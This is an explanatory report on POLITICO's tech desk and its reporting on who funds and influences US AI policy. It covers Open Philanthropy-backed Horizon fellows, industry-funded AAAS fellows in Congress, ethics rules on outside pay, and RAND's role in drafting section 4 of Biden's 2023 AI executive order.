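# POLITICO's Washington tech desk and its reporting on who influences US AI policy

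## The desk, its newsletters and the organisations it wrote about

POLITICO is an American news company that covers politics, lobbying and policymaking, largely for people who work in those fields. It began publishing in Washington in 2007 and has been owned by Axel Springer, a German media group, since 2021. Its technology desk covers how Congress, the White House and federal agencies deal with technology companies, and how those companies try to influence them. From October 2023 to May 2024, Brendan Bordelon, a reporter on the desk, published a series of reports on money and influence in AI policy. He reported that donors close to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, were funding AI policy staff and think-tank work in Washington.

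### How POLITICO earns its money

In February 2025 POLITICO's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its editor-in-chief, John Harris, wrote to readers to rebut claims on X that the federal government funded the company. Roush (2025) reprinted the letter on 6 February in *Politico leaders send out note to readers*. Eight days later, a slightly longer version went to readers of a sister publication, E&E News. In that version, *A note to our readers*, Sheikholeslami and Harris (2025) explained that advertising and sponsorship pay for the free websites and newsletters, which millions of people read. Subscriptions pay for POLITICO Pro, a service that tracks bills and regulations for companies, other organisations and some government agencies. They wrote that most Pro subscribers are in the private sector and that 90 percent renew each year. They also wrote that agencies buy Pro through ordinary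 procurement and that the company has never taken a government grant or subsidy.

These figures come from a letter the company wrote to defend itself, and they do not include a price. Pro costs far more than a newspaper subscription, and organisations rather than households buy it. Besides articles, POLITICO's sales page offers subscribers a tool that searches millions of documents and turns the results into briefings with tables and graphs. Subscribers also get fuller versions of some free newsletters, such as the complete congressional schedule advertised in POLITICO's *Shutdown threat weighs on Senate lunches* (2026). Reporters also brief subscribers, and Bordelon spoke at two such events in the summer of 2026.

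The two businesses are less separate than the letter suggests. *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025) is the issue of Morning Tech, POLITICO's technology policy newsletter, that went to Pro subscribers on 20 November 2025. Its sponsor, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had paid for two messages urging Congress to reject the App Store Freedom Act. A lobby can therefore advertise to the officials it wants to persuade in a newsletter whose reporters cover that lobby. Such sponsorship is common in the Washington trade press and is not evidence that the sponsor influenced the reporting.

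Axel Springer has its own business interest in AI. On 13 December 2023, two months after the first of Bordelon's reports, it announced an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. ChatGPT would answer some questions with summaries of articles from Axel Springer's titles, including POLITICO, with attribution and links. OpenAI could also train its models on the publisher's material, and would pay for both uses.

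### Morning Tech and Digital Future Daily

Morning Tech reaches subscribers before the working day begins. Mallory Culhane, who wrote it in early 2024, published the 6 February issue, *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation* (Culhane, 2024), at 5:45 a.m. The issue has a typical format. It opens with a chatty greeting, followed by the day's hearings with their times, one longer item, and then short items under regular headings for the White House, Congress, the courts and K Street, a byword for lobbying. It ends with links, job changes and a calendar.

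Much of the newsletter's value comes from being early. A day later, *The race to regulate deepfakes, AI before November* (Culhane, 2024) reported on a letter in which two senators pressed the Federal Communications Commission to outlaw robocalls that use cloned voices. The senators had shared the letter only with Morning Tech, and an anti-monopoly group had done the same with a letter on chip subsidies. The exchange favours people with letters to send, who gain prominence among the readers they most want to reach, and it gives the newsletter items that its rivals lack.

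Some of the newsletters' readers are also their subjects. Senator John Hickenlooper's website hosts copies of both February issues, each of which has an item about his work on AI. The advocacy group Demand Progress hosts the issue of 20 November 2025, in which Miller reported on a letter it had signed against a federal ban on state AI laws. The same issue had a scoop by Bordelon and Christine Mui, who had obtained a draft executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

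Digital Future Daily is a slower read than Morning Tech, on how new technology affects politics and power. Steve Heuser, formerly the editor of POLITICO's magazine, designed it in spring 2022, according to a staff memo that Talking Biz News published. An issue typically opens with an essay or an interview, followed by a few signed items. Unlike Morning Tech, it has no hearing schedule, and it assumes less knowledge of procedure. It suits readers who want to know, for example, why a think tank has started writing about human extinction.

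### What a personnel-move item can show

The shortest form of reporting in these newsletters is the personnel-move item, a notice that a named person has taken or left a policy job. On 7 February 2024 Culhane reported that Melika Carroll was joining the AI company Cohere as its first head of government affairs and public policy. A lobbyist or congressional aide could learn from this that Cohere had created a post to lead its dealings with governments, and whom to call. The item does not cover what Cohere wanted from Washington or whether Carroll would get it.

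Sometimes the missing information is elsewhere in the same issue. The day before, Culhane had noted that Meghan Pensyl was returning to BSA, a trade association for software companies, as a director of policy with a focus on AI and on state AI policy. In a separate item, Culhane reported BSA's agenda for the year, in which the group asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Together, the items show what BSA was lobbying for in the week of Pensyl's hiring, but not whether she wrote the agenda or agreed with it.

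These items also record double affiliations that are easy to miss later. Axios (2024), which sells a rival policy service, reported in December 2024 that Matt Perault had become head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and would also be a senior fellow at a technology policy centre at New York University. A reader who later saw him introduced only as a fellow could learn of his job at the firm from the notice.

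A single official's move to an industry job is weak evidence of influence. People change jobs for money, family or boredom, and former officials do not always favour their new employers' causes. Many moves in the same direction are more informative, so watchdog groups track them. Beaty (2026) keeps a running list for the Revolving Door Project, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*. Such a list can show that an industry and a group of officials are connected, but only documents or witnesses can show that anyone used the connection to exert influence.

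Politicians read a company's hires as signals, so a hire can affect the company's standing before the new employee has lobbied anyone. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the AI company Anthropic had irritated Trump administration officials by hiring several former Biden staffers, citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic then came close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, but called it off and promoted Sarah Heck.

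### The issue of 18 December 2023

The desk also used its newsletters to follow up on its investigations. In mid-December 2023 Bordelon reported that staff at RAND, one of the oldest American think tanks, had helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October. The following Monday's Digital Future Daily, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), opened with an interview with Bordelon.

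Ben Schreckinger suggested to his colleague Bordelon, in RAND's defence, that think tanks are supposed to be close to government. Bordelon largely agreed. He did not find it especially unusual that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, had come straight from the White House. But he was troubled by their link to effective altruism, which he associated with the leading AI companies, and by the money RAND had taken from Open Philanthropy, a foundation aligned with the movement.

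Schreckinger then raised RAND's position that the foundation's money does not influence its recommendations. Bordelon replied with a theory of indirect influence. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attaches few conditions beyond naming an area of work, but its grants are large and hard to refuse. He argued that policy experts who think existential risk (the risk that a technology causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster) gets too much attention therefore become reluctant to say so on the record. Think tanks all end up repeating the same message, which he called an "echo chamber".

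This goes further than a news report usually can, and it is harder to check. The mechanism is plausible, but its main witnesses will not speak publicly, and Bordelon named none of them. A stronger test would compare what think tanks published before and after the grants arrived, or find researchers whom a funder had turned down for having the wrong emphasis. The interview does neither, and it includes nobody from RAND or Open Philanthropy. It is best read as a reporter's interpretation of several months of conversations.

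Bordelon also described a rival camp, the "effective accelerationists", who expect AI to be transformative and good, and he described Andreessen Horowitz as close to them. Other researchers, he wrote, expect AI to develop in fits and starts like other technologies, but their view attracted little money or attention. On POLITICO's technology podcast, the host, Steven Overly, questioned Bordelon about the motives and ethics of one of the movement's biggest players in Washington.

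### The reporters

Bordelon came to POLITICO in January 2022 from *National Journal*, where he had covered technology policy for more than four years, and wrote Morning Tech for a year. In early January 2023 Heuser, by then global technology editor, told staff in a memo published by Talking Biz News that Bordelon would move to a new beat, the technology industry's influence on politics and policy. The beat covered the whole industry and began about nine months before the first report on effective altruism. In September 2023 he was covering a "light-touch" AI bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. He still held the beat in mid-2026, with AI added to its name. POLITICO's event pages for 11 June and 23 July, *AI and Tech State of Play* (2026) and *The Fault Lines of AI Safety* (2026), list him as "AI and Tech Influence Reporter".

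The desk has continued to report on who influences the president. Tech Policy Press' *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites POLITICO's report that President Trump postponed an AI order in May 2026 after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology figures objected.

Mohar Chatterjee, who trained in engineering, computer science and journalism, began at POLITICO as a fellow and made a podcast series on the dark web. After a year the company hired her to cover technology and AI, according to Talking Biz News' *Politico hires Chatterjee to cover technology*. Her May 2023 report, "AI hearing leaves Washington with 3 big questions", covered OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's Senate testimony. She has since left. Her website, in an undated text written in July 2025 or later, describes her as "most recently" POLITICO's national AI correspondent and does not name a new employer.

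Derek Robertson wrote regularly for Digital Future Daily, which covered AI alongside cryptocurrency and other new technology. In the issue of 18 December 2023 he wrote about a group of political committees, backed by Andreessen Horowitz among others, that had raised $78 million for candidates friendly to cryptocurrency. Morning Tech still listed him on its team on 7 February 2024. Its list of 20 November 2025 does not include him, but this is weak evidence that he had left, because the list also omits Mui, who had a scoop in the same issue. His job in late 2026 is unclear.

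The newsletters have changed authors several times. The latest evidence of who runs Morning Tech is Roush (2025), *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*, which announced on 24 October 2025 that Katherine Long would anchor it from the following week. Gabby Miller, who signed the issue of 20 November, had the title of Capitol Hill tech reporter by June 2026. The last Digital Future Daily team that can be named with confidence, from December 2023, was Schreckinger, Robertson and Chatterjee, with Heuser, Nate Robson and Daniella Cheslow.

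### The movement, its main funder and the institutions in the series

Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among philosophers and people who compared charities by their results. Its followers use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, which for many of them means preventing malaria or improving the welfare of farm animals. The part of the movement that matters in Washington gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Schreckinger introduced the whole movement to his readers as a Silicon Valley ideology that puts great weight on existential risk, a description that fits this part far better than the rest. Before Bordelon wrote about the movement's political reach, Laurie Clarke had reported for POLITICO on its influence in Britain in "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", published in September 2023.

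Open Philanthropy is the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, do most of their giving. It makes grants in global health, animal welfare and biosecurity as well as AI, and has been the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, recruits people with technical knowledge of AI, biotechnology and similar fields. It trains them, places them in government offices or think tanks, and pays them while they are there. Open Philanthropy's support for the institute was a main subject of Bordelon's first report.

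RAND is far older and larger. It grew out of a research project for the US Army Air Forces after the Second World War, became an independent non-profit in 1948, and still does much of its work under contract to the federal government. Matheny has led it since 2022.

Members' offices in Congress have small budgets and few scientists, and outside organisations were filling the gap with fellowships long before Horizon did. The American Association for the Advancement of Science sent its first fellows in 1973. A fellow typically stays for about a year and does much of what regular staff do, such as writing briefings and preparing questions for hearings, while the sponsor covers the salary or stipend. Congressional ethics rules allow this within limits. In December 2022, before the series began, POLITICO's Alex Thompson reported on a similar arrangement in the executive branch involving Eric Schmidt,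 Google's former chief executive, in "Ex-Google boss helps fund dozens of jobs in Biden's administration".

Companies have other ways to reach the same staff. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin at industry expense to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Congress pays those aides' salaries, whereas a sponsor pays a fellow for the whole placement.

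## Who paid for AI staff in Congress

### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Alex Thompson reported on privately funded jobs in the Biden administration in December 2022. Thompson's earlier article, "A Google billionaire's fingerprints are all over Biden's science office", published on 28 March 2022, covered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff while he worked at the office, where he became chief of staff. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, summarised the findings for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. Schmidt Futures had a similar arrangement for other staff, and the office's lawyers had urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship it funded.

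The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway Over White House* recounted that Thompson had worked from internal emails. Senator Charles Grassley (2023), an Iowa Republican, quoted one in a letter to the office's director. In that email, from August 2021, an official at the office wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. As a limited liability company, Schmidt Futures reportedly could not pay federal staff directly, so Aidinoff formally joined as a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit. The fellowship lasted six weeks.

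Schmidt also had money at stake in AI policy. Winters listed his investments in Abacus.AI, Sandbox AQ and Rebellion Defense, which was building AI to sell to the military. The report therefore identified a funder with a commercial interest, staff in an office that dealt with that interest, and emails connecting the two, but it did not prove that the money had influenced any decision. Schmidt Futures was one of more than twenty backers of the fellowship programme. Grassley, who relied on POLITICO's reporting and was asking the office for its records, did not identify a decision that the payments had changed.

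### The Horizon fellows

On 13 October 2023 Bordelon raised the same question about Congress in "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, as Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* four days later. The Horizon Institute had placed the fellows, including some in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation, and of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing his own AI bill.

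The case against this arrangement is that a donor can influence legislation without giving any fellow orders. An office with only one AI expert depends heavily on that person, who can influence which experts the senator meets, which risks go into a briefing and what a witness has to answer. If one donor pays for many of these fellows in the offices writing the first AI bills, its choice of whom to train and place can affect legislation even when every fellow is honest. Fellows also have careers to think about, and in a small field the same donor may be paying for their next job.

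Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained more bluntly that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", which he called a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner quoted him in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. "AI industry" is a loose description of Open Philanthropy, which is a foundation, not an AI company. Its links to OpenAI and Anthropic are a separate dispute.

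Some of Bordelon's claims were better supported than others. Open Philanthropy's funding of almost $3 million for the 2022 class of fellows is well documented, and Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not contest the figure when an interviewer raised it. The placements were also matters of fact that the offices could have denied. On selection, Bordelon cited an August 2022 document about which applicants the fellowship would consider. Open Philanthropy was still incubating the programme then, so the document is better evidence about the first class than about later ones. The charge of a conflict of interest was a judgment by named critics. The claim that the fellows were steering Congress towards the funder's concerns was an inference from who paid them and what the funder believed.

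Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that the foundation and Horizon were separate. In remarks reprinted by The New American, a right-wing magazine, he said Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placement. His account implies, though, that the two were at first separate in practice but not legally.

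Zwetsloot gave a fuller defence in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first train part-time for about ten weeks in how policymaking works. They then talk to possible hosts, and Horizon pays for a one- or two-year placement only if both sides want it. The host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, which Zwetsloot considered low enough to put off people who would never accept a government salary. He said Horizon turns away donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes and takes no policy positions. Its tax filing, as reproduced by Civic Intelligence, mentions a conflict-of-interest policy for selecting fellows.

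These points answer the charge that a donor gives instructions, but they are a weaker answer to the worry about who gets into the pool, because a foundation that picks a like-minded organisation does not need to pick the individuals. Zwetsloot had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy, and briefly as a contractor at OpenAI. None of this is improper, and he had a plausible account of where the idea came from. He had helped with hiring at the think tank and had found it too risky to take on technical people with no policy experience.

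Later evidence about what the fellows did in office was mixed. In 2025 the Washington Examiner found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's site mentioned export controls on chips, a cause many effective altruists support. One had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones, and his office did not reply when asked whether the fellow had helped write it. But national security hawks also want export controls, and Banks was already suspicious of China. A source close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

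### The science association and the AI companies

Bordelon's next report on congressional staff, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had sent to the Senate that autumn. They worked for Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and for the Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the programme's money, according to AAAS, and foundations, non-profits and individuals supplied the rest.

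The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023 he told the head of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, that the association's next regular class would arrive in September 2024, too late to help Congress with AI. Parikh agreed. Mundie then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, and added a small sum of his own. He insisted he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI confirmed he had not acted on its behalf. Microsoft declined to comment.

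AAAS recruited quickly. Kiri Wagstaff (2026), who became Kelly's AI adviser, recalled in a talk that she had a panel interview on 15 August 2023, received a job offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August. She had spent almost two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration. Two of the six fellows had previously worked for big technology companies.

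Horizon gave the AAAS programme $150,000, money Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists the same sum, along with $240,000 for TechCongress, another fellowship programme, and $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, through which Schmidt's money had reached the White House. Horizon therefore funded other fellowships as well as competing with them, so the number of programmes overstates how many independent sources of money they had.

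Bordelon's report and Zwetsloot's interview allow the two programmes to be set side by side as they stood in late 2023.

| | Horizon fellows | AAAS AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the idea | Zwetsloot, after hiring for a think tank | Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Who paid | Open Philanthropy at first, later with other donors | Five AI companies (about 35%); foundations, non-profits and individuals |
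| Who selected the fellows | Horizon | AAAS |
| Who decided where they worked | The fellow and the host, by mutual agreement | AAAS placed them; it gave the companies no say |
| Stated limit on donors | No money from donors seeking specific policy outcomes | No company influence on selection or placement |

The AAAS programme had the more obvious conflict of interest, because the companies funding it would have to obey whatever rules Congress wrote. But it was better protected against influence from any one company, since none paid for most of it and AAAS had been placing scientists in government for fifty years. Horizon had less commercial money but had started with one dominant funder. Donors to either programme could have influence without a veto over individual fellows. Mundie's main influence came before anyone applied, when he persuaded AAAS that Congress needed AI specialists that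 autumn and helped find the money for them.

Stretton compared the arrangement to Bank of America or Chase paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Mundie replied that good policy requires talking to the people who build the technology. That is a reason to invite them to testify, but it doesn't justify having their employers help pay the senator's staff.

The Senate offices that responded said that they, not the fellows, set policy. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would always stand up to industry. An aide to Wyden said the senator directs his office's technology work, but conceded that congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed" and that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellows. The offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Cassidy and Kelly did not respond to Bordelon's questions.

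### The rules on outside pay

Bordelon's October report, and later the Washington Examiner, gave the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for paying fellows in Congress. The Act's text does not support this. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, certain non-profits may lend an employee to a "Federal agency" for up to two years, which the agency's head may extend by two more. That term covers the executive departments and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but the definition does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The government's personnel office may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the Congressional Budget Office. The Act can explain Horizon's placements at the Defense and Commerce departments, but the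 relevant rules for fellows in Congress are each chamber's ethics rules.

Both chambers ban private subsidies for official work but exempt fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) adds that a fellow should not have duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, other than the fellow's own learning. In one of its examples, a drug company keeps paying a scientist while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her help if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

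According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a participant may not work on issues related to the funder's interest if the money comes primarily from a single company, individual or industry. On the figures AAAS gave, its fellows pass this test because 35 percent is not most of the money, although some of the other donors also had ties to the technology industry. It is harder to judge whether Horizon's first class passes. Open Philanthropy paid for almost all of it, and one couple supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. But the rule most clearly covers commercial interests, and it is unclear whether a foundation's opinion about the dangers of AI counts as an "interest". If it did, few charities could sponsor a fellow to work on the subject they know best.

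The rules look most awkward for two fellows whom Bordelon's December report mentioned only briefly. They worked for Representatives Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson through the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, which listed them as "presented by" Google and Facebook respectively. Both companies denied influencing the choice of fellow or office. Zach Graves, of the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, thought the practice was probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical.

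Enforcement is weak. The House manual acknowledges that House rules cannot technically be enforced against people who are not House employees, so responsibility falls on the member. Disclosure is better in the Senate. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report on anyone who works for more than four weeks on outside pay, and a Senate Ethics Committee guide (2021) requires forms at hiring, every quarter and at departure. These reports cover the source and amount of the pay, as POGO, Stretton's organisation, has noted, while the House has no equivalent. But even the Senate rule covers only the fellow's direct payer, so a form that names Horizon or AAAS can satisfy it without naming Open Philanthropy or Microsoft.

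### From fellows to registered lobbyists

In February 2024 Bordelon reported on lobbying, a more open form of influence, in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. According to the article, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, two non-profits concerned with extinction risk, had each registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of the year. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which is backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Center for AI Policy wanted developers to be liable for severe harms and regulators to be able to pause projects in an emergency.

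Critics told Bordelon that the campaign diverted attention from job losses and discrimination. But it is much easier to assess as evidence of influence than a fellowship, because a registered lobbyist has a client, a declared budget and a position, and legislators know they are being lobbied. The sums were small by industry standards. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

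### Horizon since the series

Horizon has grown well beyond the programme Bordelon described. The Washington Examiner reports that it has placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, besides those in the executive branch and at think tanks that include the conservative Heritage Foundation. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for the 2027 class, mentions a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives a figure of over 150, taken from Horizon's review of 2025, but this includes people who moved into policy through any of Horizon's programmes. For comparison, TechCongress, which started in 2016, has placed 123 fellows on Capitol Hill, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*.

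Horizon's finances have become harder to follow. The Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, lists $3.9 million in total contributions to Horizon that year. A grant awarded in 2023 and paid out over several years might explain the difference. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists the largest gifts in 2024 as $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, accounts through which a donor recommends grants while the fund's name goes on the tax form. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon would need a wide range of donors, but these records don't show whether it found them.

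According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money. It also has support outside the effective altruist world. Its early donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, now President Trump's science adviser, among its board members. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment for donors, reported that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. That is success for an organisation trying to fill a shortage, but a critic such as Stretton would take it to mean that the influence lasts longer than the fellowship.

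### The shortage of expertise in Congress

Defenders and critics of the fellowships mostly agree that Congress accepts them because it lacks technical expertise. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, told Bordelon that as legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, he had to form a position on a cybersecurity bill, but nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions. He asked a big technology company instead, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". TechCongress began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate donations. Moore argued that fellows who understand technology make Congress harder to lobby because they can tell when a company's claim is wrong.

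Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, pointed out that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them, a problem that cleaner funding would not solve. Moore said two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. By TechCongress's later count, 30 of its 123 fellows had become full-time congressional staff.

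Congress once had its own technology specialists in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. The office produced some 750 reports under a board of legislators balanced between the parties. Transformer put its final budget at $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money, and reported Graves's estimate that an equivalent would now cost nearer $100 million. Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a technology assessment team, which Kosar called "better than nothing". The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100.

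Companies have found ways to brief Congress's permanent staff. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) used travel disclosures to trace trips run by the Innovative Future Collective, a non-profit that took senior aides to technology companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. Twelve of its fifteen advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies. The industry-funded trip to Austin in May 2026 included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Shaw reported that four days after the aides returned, two representatives released a 269-page draft bill that would bar states from passing new AI rules for three years. A draft that long must have been mostly written before the trip, so the timing is poor evidence that the trip changed the text, but companies did have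 three days with the people handling the bill just before its release.

Trips like these weaken the case for simply abolishing fellowships, because an office that lost its fellow would still need to get advice from someone. Kosar told Transformer that privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but he also asked why Congress relies on private money for people it could hire itself. Irwin (2026) reports in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no representative appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI as of October 2026. Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting the first such person for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He does not sit on the committees that handle major AI legislation, where most of the existing specialists work.

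## RAND and the 2023 executive order

Bordelon's "Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order", published on 16 December 2023, described RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. It raised a more serious matter than the fellowships, because a senator can ignore a fellow's advice and most bills fail, but an executive order directs federal agencies from the day the president signs it.

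### What Bordelon reported

Bordelon relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an unnamed AI researcher's account. He reported that Jeff Alstott, RAND's senior information scientist, and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4 of the order, on safety and security. This summary of his reporting comes from a letter to RAND by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in September 2024.

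Cruz also wrote that Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had "openly admitted" the help days before Biden signed. If the remark comes from the recording, as seems likely, Matheny was speaking to his own staff, so "openly" overstates how public it was. The remark is still good evidence that RAND took part, since he had little reason to invent a role in front of colleagues who would know better, but it is weaker evidence of how much RAND contributed, because chief executives tend to talk up their organisation's successes to staff.

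Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, quoted the unnamed researcher distinguishing a "technical assistance operation", which helps officials carry out their own priorities, from an "influence operation". The researcher thought RAND had become the latter by acting as "the initial recommender for key provisions". RAND did not deny that it had proposed parts of the order, but disagreed that this was improper. By Cruz's account, its spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quoted the spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, defending the work as part of RAND's purpose of studying important topics and sharing the results.

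Bordelon reported that Matheny and Alstott had worked together at the White House science office and the National Security Council before RAND, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, repeated this from his article. The two knew how a White House drafts an order, and probably knew some of the people drafting this one.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Bordelon had already covered RAND's funding in his October article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. It also funded fellows at RAND through Horizon. Hiday said that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis.

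Cruz's letter gives a figure of $16 million for 2023, which appears to be a different sum from Bordelon's "more than $15 million" rather than a rounding of it. Cruz counted only grants for work on AI, and his footnotes cite a gift that Bordelon's October report did not include. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order and too late to pay for much of the drafting. The three gifts total $26 million.

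Matheny could spend all three gifts at his discretion. This makes it less likely that the foundation dictated particular projects, but it also means the foundation was backing a person whose views it knew. After the controversy, it gave a further $6 million, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, again to be spent at Matheny's discretion. He allocated it to the centre whose director, according to Cruz's footnotes, is Alstott.

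### Alstott's licensing proposal

On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by Pierre Omidyar of eBay. Under the proposal, a company would need government permission to develop or release advanced AI. According to Bordelon's October report, Alstott wanted Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems and said he had shown the proposal to about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

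Hiday confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final. That is a reasonable explanation for not publishing it, though it explains less well why Alstott wanted his name kept out of it, since a draft can carry its author's name. But RAND did not hide its support for licensing, which Matheny recommended to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*.

The date matters more than the secrecy, because dozens of staffers already had Alstott's detailed proposal in the month of the first gift. He can hardly have developed it because of the money. Open Philanthropy more likely funded people who already held these views, and the money then helped them do more work and reach more officials.

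### What section 4 required

Section 4's main requirement applied to companies developing what the order called dual-use foundation models. These are powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) and how they protected those weights (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

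Biden left the permanent criteria to the Commerce Department but set interim thresholds. The reporting duty applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or single calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster also had to report it if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

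These requirements were not a licensing system, because a company above the threshold could train and release its model without permission as long as it reported what the order required.

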